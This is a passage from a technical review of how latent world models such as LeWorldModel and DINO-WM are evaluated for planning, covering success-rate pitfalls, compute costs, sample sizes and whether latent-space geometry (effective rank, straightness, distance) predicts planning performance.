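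Jia and colleagues also checked whether the encoder or the distance was the problem. They applied the same cost function to the picture of the state the agent actually reached, instead of the model's prediction. Successful plans had a lower cost than failed ones 94% of the time, compared with 54% for predicted costs, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The encoder and the distance were therefore good enough on these tasks, and the weak part was the predictor.

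The result is different on PushT. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* made the same substitution and measured regret, which is how much worse the top-scored candidate was than the best one available. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best candidate, and 1 means doing no better than random choice. For JEPA-WM's final candidates, using the real outcome cut regret from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on PushT. Even a perfect predictor would barely have improved the choice among those PushT candidates.

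Very few researchers measure exploitation directly. The position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* defines an exploitability gap, which is the value the model predicts for a plan or policy optimised against it, minus the value achieved in the real environment. In a survey of about forty works that use world models for planning, policy learning or related purposes, it found essentially none that reported this gap. (VIScore has a related component that needs no simulator.)

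### The step that the planner scores

Even the choice of which predicted step to score can make a good model look bad. Suppose a planner simulates 25 moves, executes the first 5 and then replans. If it scores only the position after move 25, a plan that waits for 10 moves and then goes to the goal can score as well as one that leaves immediately. An agent that kept choosing the waiting plan would never reach the goal, because it would always replan before the wait ended.

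Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied this mismatch in models like LeWorldModel. When they scored the step at which the agent would stop and replan, performance recovered on PushT and TwoRoom. Scoring every step helped on a broader set of tasks. The original LeWorldModel test avoids the mismatch because the agent executes the whole plan before replanning.

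Better timing was not enough in Far Door, a deceptive version of TwoRoom where a short distance to the goal is a poor guide to the route. The best method that reduced each plan to a single latent cost had a success rate of 26.5%. When the planner was given waypoints and a local controller to move between them, the success rate rose to between 78.8% and 92.7%. A low score from the first method would therefore have been weak evidence against the learned representation. But retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well, so the higher scores aren't clear evidence for the model either.

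A planning success rate also depends on the distance to the goal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) used the real simulator as a perfect predictor on sixteen Metaworld tasks, to separate prediction errors from the effect of the target's location. It concludes that a model can guide planning only when the target is close to the end of the imagined trajectory. According to Jia and colleagues, the goal in the official Metaworld protocol for JEPA-WM is too far away for any single plan to reach. Failures under that protocol may be due more to the length of the plan than to the model.

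### What counts as a goal, and as success

Maes and colleagues reported a success rate of about 87% for LeWorldModel in TwoRoom. Singh ran their released model through an independent version of the test, with several definitions of the goal:

| Goal | Moves allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 25 moves later | 50 | 84% |
| Frame 100 moves later | 50 | 12% |
| Frame 100 moves later | 150 | 14% |
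| The recorded episode's own target | 150 | 8% |

Only the first row, which uses the settings in the released configuration file, is consistent with the published figure. Singh reports that the paper's appendix gave the settings in the third row. Another version of the appendix agrees with the configuration file, so the authors may have corrected it.

The first and last rows use the same 50 episodes, the same weights and the same planner. Success fell by 76 points even though the agent had three times as many moves.

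The goals 100 moves away are unusual. Recordings stop at 101 frames, so such a goal can only come from an episode that ran to the limit, and it is wherever the agent was in the last frame. The agent had reached its own target in just 1.5% of these episodes. The goals are still reachable. A scripted agent that knew the true positions reached all 220 that Singh gave it.

Mistakes in the test can also produce believable numbers. Singh once supplied the actions at the wrong scale and got a 46% success rate, and every automatic check passed. The mistake was visible in the failed episodes, which had far overshot their goals.

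Even in a carefully controlled comparison, a success rate can be a poor basis for general claims about what is hard for a type of model. Singh matched goals for distance and registered the analysis in advance. With one model, the agent reached 79.1% of goals in the same room and 40.0% of goals in the other room. Correcting the action scale cut the gap from 39 points to 13, and with a different model the gap was −6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

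The definition of success can change which method looks better. On PushT, Jia and colleagues found that DINO-WM's plans succeeded in 79 of 96 episodes when only the block had to reach its goal pose. Under the official rule, which also requires the pusher to end in the right place, the same plans succeeded in 62. A modified planner that considered only plans ending with the pusher at its goal succeeded in 75 under both rules, so it was worse than the standard planner under the first rule and better under the second.

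Like a probe, a planning test needs a baseline. In 90 short tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, planning succeeded 75 times with one world model and 80 times with another. An agent that stood still succeeded 69 times, because many of the tasks required almost no movement. In TwoRoom, random actions reached 18% of the nearby goals.

### A more accurate predictor can plan worse

A low planning score does not always mean that a model predicts poorly, as Singh's comparison of three LeWorldModel-style models shows. The first was an early attempt, trained before Singh fixed the data pipeline, the second was the released model, and the third was Singh's corrected version. Prediction error is relative to a baseline that predicts no movement, so lower is better and a score of 1 is no better than the baseline.

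| Model | One-step error | 25 moves away, 50 allowed | 100 away, 50 allowed | 100 away, 150 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempt | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The corrected version is about seven times more accurate than the early attempt. It did better on nearby goals, but with only 50 episodes the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). It did much worse on distant goals. With 50 moves allowed, it failed on 18 goals that the early attempt reached and reached only one that the early attempt missed.

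The two more accurate models also overshot. With 50 moves, the agent finished farther from the goal on average than one taking random actions. Tripling the number of moves raised the success rate by 26 points for the early attempt, but by only 2 and 6 points for the other two.

This is strong evidence that one-step accuracy is an unreliable way to choose a long-range planner, but not that accuracy itself harms planning. The comparison included only three models, each trained once. The early attempt also received one frame of history while the others received three, which could explain the difference.

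*The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a follow-up by Singh, suggests that the cost function is the main problem. The original cost, latent distance, was a poor guide to distant goals. When Singh replaced it with a small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two frames, success on those goals rose from 26% to 98%, with the same encoder and predictor. The original 26% therefore greatly understated what the model had learned about TwoRoom.

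### The case for planning

None of this makes planning the wrong test. The position paper argues that evidence should match what people claim a model is useful for. It arranges existing tests on a ladder, from weaker to stronger evidence that a model helps with decisions:

| Level | What the test asks |
|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look realistic? |
| L1 | Does the prediction match what happened next in a recording? |
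| L2 | Does the prediction fit the instructions and the scene? |
| L3 | Does it obey basic physics and geometry? |
| L4 | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? |
| L5 | Does the model predict reward, progress or success accurately? |
| L6 | Does it put policies in the right order? |
| L7 | Does using the model lead to better decisions? |

The paper considers planning success (L7) the most direct evidence for a model meant for decision-making, but calls it "entangled" because it depends on the optimiser, the planning horizon and the rest of the pipeline. The paper recommends reporting results from L4 to L6 alongside it. Most of the works it surveys don't do this, and many report only L1 and L7, which leaves a large gap between predicting a recording and completing a task.

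The levels are not a strict sequence, so a model can do badly at L0 and well at L7. The paper treats linear probes as a check on the representation rather than as a separate level, and warns that a model can pass a shallow probe without learning how states lead to one another.

The ladder is an argument about what different results can support, and nobody has tested whether it predicts which models will work. Still, it is hard to dispute that people who will use a model for planning eventually need to know whether planning with it works. A high success rate in a well-chosen test is good evidence that it does, but a low rate is much harder to learn from because many things other than the model can cause it.

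Better reporting would remove some of the ambiguity. The position paper proposes that authors declare a "decision contract", which states the tasks, the type of policy, the available actions, the horizon and the intended use. Vesessook and Yang would add how often the agent replans and which step the planner scores. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* recommends also reporting the success rate without replanning and a direct measure of how well the model ranks candidate plans. However, improving that ranking may not improve planning. In the same paper, two learned scorers ranked fixed sets of candidates better than the original cost function did, but neither raised the success rate.

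Researchers who propose tests that need less computation still validate them against planning success. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), for instance, reports that Wu and colleagues' measures track planning success far better than probe accuracy does. This is a sensible way to validate a test, but the success rates have the same complications as before. If the planner searches too little or the goals are beyond its reach, a good test of the model may agree poorly with the success rates.

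## What does a planning test cost, and which models can take it?

A standard planning test of 50 episodes takes a few minutes for a small model like LeWorldModel and over an hour for DINO-WM. Distinguishing two models with similar success rates requires many more episodes, which can take days with models like DINO-WM.

### Counting the predictions

On PushT, with 300 action sequences per round, 30 rounds and five predictions per sequence, one plan takes

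300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictor steps

The number of predictor steps in a test also depends on how often the agent replans. In Maes and colleagues' test, each episode has 50 moves and each plan covers 25, so the agent makes at most two plans per episode. On PushT, 50 episodes therefore take up to 100 plans, or 4.5 million predictor steps. The other three tasks use 10 rounds per plan instead of 30, so each takes up to 1.5 million steps. If the agent replanned after every block of five moves, it would need up to ten plans per episode, and the PushT total would rise to 22.5 million.

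### One vector or a grid of them

Every model tested this way needs the same number of predictor steps, but the amount of computation per step differs. DINO-WM's predictor processes about 200 tokens per picture, one for each small patch, while LeWorldModel's processes only one. Most transformer layers process each token separately, so in DINO-WM they do about 200 times as much work. The attention layers also compare every token with every other, which takes about 40,000 comparisons per picture instead of one.

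The measured gap is smaller than this suggests. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel completes a full plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. A GPU processes many tokens in parallel, so a very small model probably leaves much of the GPU idle.

Chen timed complete tests, including the simulator:

| Length of test | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 episodes | about 3 minutes | about 1.4 hours |
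| 100 episodes | about 7 minutes | about 2.8 hours |

The two sets of figures roughly agree. At one second per plan, LeWorldModel would take under two minutes to make 100 plans. DINO-WM, at 48 seconds per plan, would take 80 minutes. The simulator and other overheads could account for the rest of LeWorldModel's three minutes. Chen presents the times as specific to one setup, so they are only a guide for other laboratories.

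Larger models widen the gap. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several latent world models on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes, in *AD-E2E-JEPA*. They considered CEM too computationally demanding for driving, so they used each model to choose from 256 ready-made trajectories, making eight predictions for each. This took only 2,048 predictor steps per scene, less than a twentieth as many as a PushT plan. Even so, DINO-WM took 91.8 seconds per scene and JEPA-WM took 101.0, compared with 0.7 for LeWorldModel.

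At that speed, the full test of 12,146 scenes would have taken the two slower models over 10 days each, so Zhu and colleagues scored them on 100 scenes. Those scenes seem to have been easier than average. LeWorldModel's chosen trajectories ended 12.4 metres from the true endpoint on the 100 scenes and 14.6 metres on the full set. For AD-E2E-JEPA, the model the paper introduces, the error rose from 4.2 to 6.3 metres. The slower models might well have done worse on the full set too, but nobody has tested them on it.

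### Equal search is not equal compute

Giving every model 9,000 candidate sequences makes the comparison uneven, because DINO-WM then uses far more computation than LeWorldModel. When Maes and colleagues also compared the two with the same total number of arithmetic operations, LeWorldModel did much better than DINO-WM on both PushT and OGBench-Cube, reversing the usual ranking on the cube task.

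Comparing models at equal search comes closer to testing how well each one guides a planner, but comparing them at equal compute is more relevant to someone who has to run the agent on particular hardware.

Planning time can also affect whether an agent succeeds. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added deadlines to the four usual tasks and counted planning time toward them. LeWorldModel's average success rate was 82% on the ordinary tasks and 12% with deadlines. Success rates from ordinary planning tests don't reflect planning time, because the simulator pauses while the agent plans.

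### How much can 50 episodes show?

A success rate measured on n episodes has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true success rate. With 50 episodes and a true rate of 50%, this is 7 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. At a true rate of 90% the standard error is still 4 points.

Many papers also evaluate with the same random seed, which determines the 50 starting positions and goals the agent gets. Wu and colleagues trained a variant of LeWorldModel called VIS-WM, which scored 98% on PushT with the usual seed and 92% with three new ones. LeWorldModel dropped from 96% to 91%. In TwoRoom, VIS-WM's lead over LeWorldModel shrank from 10 points to 2.

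Training several copies of a model doesn't solve this, because every copy is tested on the same 50 goals. Their scores may be close together, which would make the result look more precise than it is. Wu and colleagues therefore use the results from the new seeds as their main estimate, and recommend that others use several evaluation seeds too.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, got a lower figure again for LeWorldModel on PushT:

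| Source | Episodes | LeWorldModel's success on PushT |
|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues | The same 50 for each of three trained models | 96% |
| Wu and colleagues | Three new sets of 50 | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 for each of three trained models | 91% |
| Li and colleagues | 100 held-out episodes | 85% |

Some of this spread may come from differences between the trained models or the test setups. But the spread is more than twice as large as many improvements that papers in this area report.

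To separate two models reliably, a tester needs far more than 50 episodes. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of episodes for each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to models 5 points apart, using Chen's times for 50 episodes:

| True success rates | Episodes per model | Time at LeWorldModel's speed | Time at DINO-WM's speed |
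|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 | 1.6 hours | 44 hours |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 | 26 minutes | 12 hours |

These times are for one model, so comparing two models of DINO-WM's size with success rates near 50% would take over three and a half days on one such setup.

Running both models on the same starts and goals can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. The difference then depends only on episodes where one model succeeds and the other fails. Suppose only the better model succeeds in 10% of episodes, and only the worse model succeeds in 5%. The gap is still 5 points, but about 460 episodes are enough to detect it, even with success rates near 50%. Pairing helps less when the two models tend to fail on different episodes.

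### What the planner needs from a model

Reka objects that planning tests exclude pixel-only video generators, which have no cost function over internal states. This objection applies even to stable-worldmodel, which Reka considers the strongest planning benchmark.

Researchers can plan with a video generator if they add a way to compare its frames with the goal picture. But the result then depends on that comparison as well as on the model, and generating the frames is slow. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives about 4 minutes per action for planning with generated pixels, and about 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input. At ten actions per episode, 50 episodes would take about 33 hours with the pixel generator and just over 2 hours with V-JEPA 2-AC.

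Reka's WorldModelGym needs no cost function because it doesn't use a planner. A separately trained agent acts in the real environment but sees only the frames the world model predicts. The test divides the agent's score by the score it gets when it sees the real frames. A ratio near 1 means the agent loses little by relying on the model. The model receives the real observations again at fixed intervals, because even a good model can't predict which of several random outcomes will occur.

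This test also has an interface limit, because the agent needs frames to look at and LeWorldModel normally has no decoder to turn its internal state into images. Maes and colleagues trained one to visualise the latents, and a tester could do the same for any frozen model. Decoder errors would then lower the world model's score, much as a badly chosen cost function would lower a video generator's.

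### Is planning getting cheaper?

Planning has become much faster in 2026, but many of the gains come from new kinds of model, so they do little to speed up tests of existing ones.

Zhang and colleagues report that Fast-JEPA takes 10.9 milliseconds per plan, compared with 730 for LeWorldModel on the same type of GPU, and has an average success rate of 96.5% on the four usual tasks. A small network that proposes actions uses the world model to build a first plan, and CEM then searches near it. The predictor also takes the current latent and a whole action sequence and predicts the final latent in one step, without predicting the intermediate states.

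Let N be the number of candidates per round, I the number of rounds and H the number of predictions in a rollout. If W is the cost of one prediction and G the cost of one call to the action network, the main costs of a plan are:

- CEM with ordinary rollouts: (NI + 1)HW
- Fast-JEPA: HG + (H + NI)W

(The extra 1 is for scoring the final average plan.) With LeWorldModel's PushT settings, this is 45,005 predictions for ordinary CEM and 9,005 for Fast-JEPA, plus five calls to the action network. One-step prediction can therefore make planning at most five times faster. When Zhang and colleagues put the chain of predictions back, Fast-JEPA took 20.5 milliseconds, so in practice one-step prediction made it about twice as fast. Most of the 67-fold speedup presumably comes from searching much less.

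The first plan makes the small search possible. Average success fell to 68% without it, but was still 94% with the first plan alone and no search. Fast-JEPA is a good controller, but its success rate is weak evidence about the world model's predictions, because much of that success comes from the action network. The method also can't be applied directly to an existing LeWorldModel checkpoint, which has neither the action network nor a predictor trained to skip ahead.

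The same applies to the model in *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026), which predicts the latent after each prefix of an action sequence (the first block of actions, the first two, and so on) in parallel. Zhang and colleagues measured its planning time at 390 milliseconds, about half of LeWorldModel's. But training it on the four tasks took 188 GPU-hours, compared with 18 for LeWorldModel, and a faster test would save far less than that difference.

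AD-E2E-JEPA plans about a hundred times faster than DINO-WM because it compresses the latent. A small learned network takes the patch vectors from a frozen image encoder and reduces the number of vectors by a factor of 16 and the dimensions of each by a factor of 4. With the same 256 candidates, planning takes 0.8 seconds per scene, compared with 91.8 seconds for DINO-WM.

Compression loses some accuracy. On the 100 shared scenes, with the same training data, the trajectory AD-E2E-JEPA chose ended 4.2 metres from the true endpoint, compared with 3.9 for DINO-WM. But AD-E2E-JEPA gave the true trajectory the best score in only 27% of scenes, compared with 40% for DINO-WM. With more data and training on longer rollouts, AD-E2E-JEPA's share rose to 47%. So compression may well be the better way to build a driving model, but evaluating DINO-WM still requires running it.

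Li and colleagues keep the model unchanged and look for a smaller search that does almost as well. They run the small and full searches on the same development episodes and count the successes the small one loses or gains. They accept the small search once the estimated probability that it lowers the success rate by no more than 2 points reaches 95%. Across 16 combinations of model and task, the accepted search averaged 30% of the full search's size, ranging from 3.3% to 80%.

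The full search in these experiments was 30 rounds of CEM, whereas Maes and colleagues already used only 10 rounds outside PushT. Converting the results for LeWorldModel into rounds makes the savings look less dramatic:

| Task | Rounds used by Maes and colleagues | Rounds accepted by Li and colleagues | Success with 30 rounds | Success with accepted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 30 | 15 | 85% | 88% |
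| OGBench-Cube | 10 | 4 | 71% | 74% |
| Reacher | 10 | 24 | 82% | 82% |
| TwoRoom | 10 | 9 | 91% | 91% |

The procedure stops at the first acceptable search size, which may not be the smallest that would work, so the figure for Reacher doesn't prove that 10 rounds are too few.

On new episodes, 14 of the 16 accepted searches scored within 2 points of the full search. The largest shortfall was 6 points, for Fast LeWorldModel on PushT. Chance may explain much of it, because the small search scored 89% on both the development and the new episodes, while the full search rose from 90% to 95%.

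This approach suits someone who will run one model many times. It is less useful for testing dozens of checkpoints once each, because finding the right search size requires full searches on up to 100 episodes. A tester could reuse one checkpoint's search size for the rest, but would have to check that it suits them all.

Li and colleagues propose a second change that doesn't have this drawback. The planners they examined re-encoded the current observations and the goal in every round, although neither changes during planning. Encoding them once made planning up to 2.45 times faster and didn't change the outcome of any episode, so it is worth doing in any planning test that uses such a planner.

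Shrinking the search eventually stops saving much time. For a model called PRISM on the cube task, a search 15 times smaller (600 sequences instead of 9,000) made planning only about three times faster, cutting the time per episode from 34.3 to 10.9 seconds. If time rises linearly with the number of sequences, about 9 seconds per episode would remain however small the search became.

Changing the search method can also change the gap between models. On PushT, LeWorldModel's lead over PLDM shrank from 18 points to 4 when Maes and colleagues replaced CEM with Adam, a gradient-based method. Success rates from a new, faster planner may therefore not be comparable with published ones.

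### Where the cost still matters

The complaint that planning tests take too much computation is weak for models of LeWorldModel's size. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, training takes about 4.5 GPU-hours per task, so a three-minute test adds around 1%. Testing after each of the ten epochs with three evaluation seeds would take 1.5 hours, which is noticeable but manageable.

Planning tests take much longer for models that use a grid of patch vectors, and longer still for those that generate pixels. Even a rough test of these models can take hours, and a precise comparison can take days.

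The time a planning test takes also matters to anyone developing a faster test, because they must compare its results with planning success rates for many checkpoints. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues used 103 checkpoints with three evaluation seeds each, or 309 planning tests. At the speeds Chen measured, these would take about 15 hours for models like LeWorldModel and 18 days for models like DINO-WM. That may be why both papers validated their tests mainly on LeWorldModel and its variants, even though these models have the least need for a faster test.

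## Does the shape of the latent space predict how well a model plans?

The shape of the latent space predicts planning performance to some extent. In simple navigation tasks, a planner that minimises latent distance tends to reach distant goals if latent distance keeps rising with true distance. This link is much less reliable in other tasks, and two other measures of shape, effective rank and straightness, predict planning poorly on their own. All three measures take very little work because the tester only has to encode the logged frames once and calculate the measures from the latents, without fitting anything.

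### Effective rank

Effective rank comes from research on image encoders. Developers who trained encoders without labels had to fit probes for many tasks to find out which encoder was best, and *RankMe* (2022) offered a way to skip that step. It relies on a common fault, in which an encoder leaves many of the latent's dimensions nearly unused. The tester encodes a sample of images, stacks the latents into a matrix and computes its singular values σ_k, which measure how widely the latents spread in each direction. Then

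p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

For a latent of 192 numbers, the effective rank is 192 if the latents spread equally in every direction and 1 if they all lie along one line. On image tasks, a higher effective rank correlated with better downstream results, so it could substitute for the probes.

Two related scores refine the idea. Kumar Krishna Agrawal and colleagues proposed α-ReQ in the same year. It measures how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next by fitting a power law, λ_k ∝ k^(−α), and they interpret an α near 1 as a good sign. LiDAR, which Vimal Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses several distorted copies of each image. A direction counts only to the extent that it separates different images better than it separates copies of the same one, so random noise doesn't raise the score.

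These scores predict how well a probe will do, but a planner relies on Euclidean distance, which includes differences along every direction in the latent. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost et al., 2026) shows that a direction with variance λ contributes 2λ, on average, to the squared distance between two random latents. If all 192 directions have equal variance and only two encode the dot's position in TwoRoom, position makes up about 1% of the squared distance, and the rest is irrelevant to the task.

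By this reasoning, a lower rank might help planning, and some evidence supports this. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) loosens LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term by applying it to subspaces of the latent. Its effective rank was lower than LeWorldModel's in all four tasks, and fell most in TwoRoom and OGBench-Cube, where planning success also rose most. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports an effective rank of 18.6 for a model that reached 66% of distant TwoRoom goals, and 67.8 for one that reached 26%.

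But a lower effective rank isn't always better either, because a collapsed model has the lowest rank of all. Effective rank also doesn't show which directions have the variance. It could fall by the same amount whether the model shrinks the directions that encode the background, which would help a planner, or the ones that encode the block, which would hurt it.

Comparing published effective ranks is also risky, because *RankMe* normalises singular values while *Sub-JEPA* normalises variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. The squashed encoder described earlier, which shrinks one of two directions by a factor of ten, has an effective rank of 1.36 by the first method and 1.06 by the second. In *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026), effective ranks ranged from 74 to 111 out of a possible 192, all higher than the value for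 Singh's worse planner. Effective rank is useful as a warning of collapse, but there is no obvious value to aim for.

### Straightness

Straightness measures how far the latents of a recording keep moving in the same direction. With v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t for the displacement between two consecutive latents, it is the average over the recording of

cos(v_t, v_{t+1}) = v_t · v_{t+1} / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_{t+1}‖)

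A value of 1 means a straight path, 0 a right-angled turn at every step, and −1 constant reversal.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect straight latent paths to help planning. The first is that straight-line distance is a misleading measure of progress along a curved path. If the latents of a recording run around a circle, the distance from the start rises for half the circle and then falls while the agent is still moving on, whereas on a straight path it never falls.

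The second reason applies to planners that follow gradients. These work badly when the cost is much steeper in some directions than in others, and the condition number measures that imbalance. For a linear model, z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t, and a plan of K steps, Wang and colleagues prove that

condition number ≤ κ(B)² × [(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)]^{2(K−1)}

where ε = ‖A − I‖ measures how far the latent would drift without any action, and κ(B) is how unevenly actions move the latent. For a plan of five steps, the second factor is about 5 when ε = 0.1, and 6,561 when ε = 0.5.

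The formula also shows that latent distances can be misleading even when paths are straight. If a dot moves in a straight line, the squashed encoder produces a perfectly straight path, as a faithful one does. But its κ(B) is 10, so the condition number is 100 even with ε = 0, and the distances are as misleading as before.

Wang and colleagues added a penalty on curvature to the training loss and planned by gradient descent. Many of the gains were large. With a small image encoder trained from scratch and a single vector per picture, success with replanning rose from 68% to 97% on Wall, a task similar to TwoRoom, and from 70% to 83% on PushT. In a maze with goals 50 steps away, success rose from 48% to 99% with a version that kept a grid of vectors. Some PushT results did not improve. For example, success without replanning was 71.3% before and 70.7% after with the same grid encoder.

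They also noticed that training on prediction alone straightens paths somewhat, presumably because straight paths are easier to predict.

Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, tried the same penalty on LeWorldModel. It made the paths straighter in all four tasks, but planning clearly improved in only two:

| Task | CEM, original | CEM, straightened | Gradient descent, original | Gradient descent, straightened |
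|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 89% | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| OGBench-Cube | 63% | 73% | 59% | 65% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 97% | 41% | 65% |
| Reacher | 83% | 81% | 77% | 81% |

Fu and Ning tested straightening as a rival to their own method, though they tuned its strength for each task. One reason for the mixed results may be that a good latent path should turn when the agent turns, rather than always being straight. Their own method trains the angles between latent displacements to match the angles between actions. With CEM, it scored 92% on PushT and 77% on the cube task, but 81% on Reacher, where the movement of the arm's tip depends heavily on how the arm is already bent.

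All of this evidence is about straightening as a training method. A tester needs evidence that the straighter of two finished models is usually the better planner. Wang and colleagues found this pattern within each type of encoder, but they also chose the strength of the penalty for some models by running planning tests, and the best value varied from 0.001 to 0.1. So even they could not assume that a straighter model would plan better. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints, the correlation between straightness and planning success was +0.20 on PushT, 0.00 on Reacher and −0.35 on TwoRoom.

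### Does latent distance rise with true distance?

A more direct test checks the quantity that the planner minimises, which is the distance between latents. It takes pairs of logged frames and compares the distance between their latents with the true distance between the states. This does not require fitting a probe, but it still needs the true positions as labels.

A model can do well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. *Latent geometry of world models* (Černý, 2026) found that DreamerV1, an older agent, encoded its position in simple mazes almost linearly, but latent distance did not reliably track true distance.

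*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* has the most detailed results for LeWorldModel. Singh took recorded positions from TwoRoom, encoded the pictures and compared the two distances for 7,140 pairs. These are the averages for the corrected model from Singh's earlier study:

| True distance | Pairs | Average latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 648 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 1,288 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 1,208 | 19.7 |
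| 60–80 | 1,329 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 960 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 733 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 691 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 283 | 19.9 |

As distance from the goal increases, latent distance rises at first, is almost flat beyond 80 units, and falls slightly beyond 120. A planner far from its goal therefore gets almost no guidance, and moving farther away can even reduce the latent distance it minimizes.

The planning failures fit this well. Of the goals 100 moves away, the agent reached all that were less than 60 units from the start, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures, it finished farther from the goal than it had started. The predictor was not an obvious cause of these failures, since its error 75 moves ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 moves ahead.

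Singh then made the same measurement on four checkpoints, including the three compared earlier. The table gives the Spearman correlation between latent and true distance, which is 1 if the two distances rank the pairs in the same order. Success is measured on goals 100 moves away, with 150 moves allowed.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Spearman correlation | Change in latent distance, 80 to 300 units | Success |
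|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempt | 0.829 | 0.872 | +38.6% | 80% |
| Another early run | not given | 0.846 | +34.9% | 66% |
| Corrected version | 0.116 | 0.445 | −3.3% | 26% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 0.423 | −2.2% | 14% |

The models rank in the same order by correlation as by planning success, while the model with the lowest one-step error is one of the two poor planners. Singh's description of success as inversely ordered by one-step accuracy isn't quite right, because the released model predicts less accurately than the corrected version and also plans worse.

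The result is striking, but the sample is very small. Four models would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the table really shows two good models and two bad ones. The gap between 26% and 14% is six episodes out of 50. Singh trained or tested a single copy of each model, in one environment. The two good planners also had less history and encoded actions differently, so something other than the distances could explain their better planning.

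Singh's stronger evidence comes from changing only the planner's cost function. One replacement used a linear probe to decode positions from the latents, then measured the distance between them. The other was the step-estimating network mentioned earlier, which Singh trained without any positions.

| Cost | Corrected version | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
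| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The learned cost function did less well on the released model because Singh had first trained it on encoded frames, but a planner applies it to predicted latents. On the released model, its error was 74% higher for predicted latents than for encoded ones, compared with 3% higher on the corrected model. Training on both kinds of latent reduced the 74% gap to 11%, and the 34% in the table includes this change.

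The distance test measures only how well a latent space suits one cost function, so a model that fails it may still plan very well with another. Singh suggests that the most accurate predictor becomes the best at planning toward distant goals once the cost function is sound, but the comparison is incomplete because the early runs did not use the new cost function.

### Distance in space or distance in steps?

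Two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close in space but many moves apart. Even if distance in the latent space matched straight-line distance perfectly, it would give a poor score to the first half of any detour, when the agent has to move away from the goal to reach the door.

Singh checked this with pairs of positions that were equally far apart in a straight line, some in the same room and some in different rooms. The learned number of steps was 24% higher on average for pairs in different rooms than for pairs in the same room, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. Decoded positions give the same distance in both cases by construction, which probably explains some of the gap between 88% and 98%.

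Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, found much the same with more models and larger tests. Their cost is a small network that takes two latents and predicts how many frames separate them, trained on 100,000 pairs from recordings. The world model stays frozen, and the planner uses the network in place of latent distance. On distant TwoRoom goals, with three training runs of each model:

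| Cost | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 7.0% | 32.7% |
| Trajectory reachability | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| The same network trained on shuffled labels | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The network behind the 96.7% figure was trained without any of the episodes that supplied the test goals, so it hadn't memorised them.

Li and colleagues also traced the cause. A linear probe recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.998, but the directions it used accounted for only 0.5–0.7% of the planner's cost, close to the 1% in the equal-variance example above. When they computed the distance from those directions alone, success on a similar set of goals rose from 1.7% to 90.8%. When they used only the other directions, success stayed at 1.7%.

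The wall seems to matter less than one might expect. When planning with latent distance, LeWorldModel reached 10% of distant goals in the same room, where no wall was in the way. On the similar set, planning with straight-line distance between decoded positions reached 94.2% of goals, compared with 97.5% for the learned number of steps. Most of the gain came from using a planning objective that keeps rising with distance.

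The learned cost works only over distances like those in its training pairs. Success fell from 97.5% to 37% when the pairs were at most 50 frames apart. The cost also failed completely when the recordings contained too few trips through the door, and when Li and colleagues rotated the wall. On PushT, where the cost needed labels from the simulator, success rose from 40% to 53% for goals 50 moves away and from 16% to 22% for goals 75 moves away. Better distances are not enough for a task that depends on pushing an object accurately.

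Someone testing a model could avoid labels by comparing the latent distance between two observations with the number of frames between them in the same recording. The frame count would overstate the actual distance wherever the recorded agent wandered, and this method can't compare places that no single recording connects.

### Commute time

Another candidate for the right distance is commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back. If the states form a graph whose Laplacian matrix has eigenvectors u_k and eigenvalues λ_k, then

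C(s, s′) = vol(G) × Σ_k (u_k(s) − u_k(s′))² / λ_k

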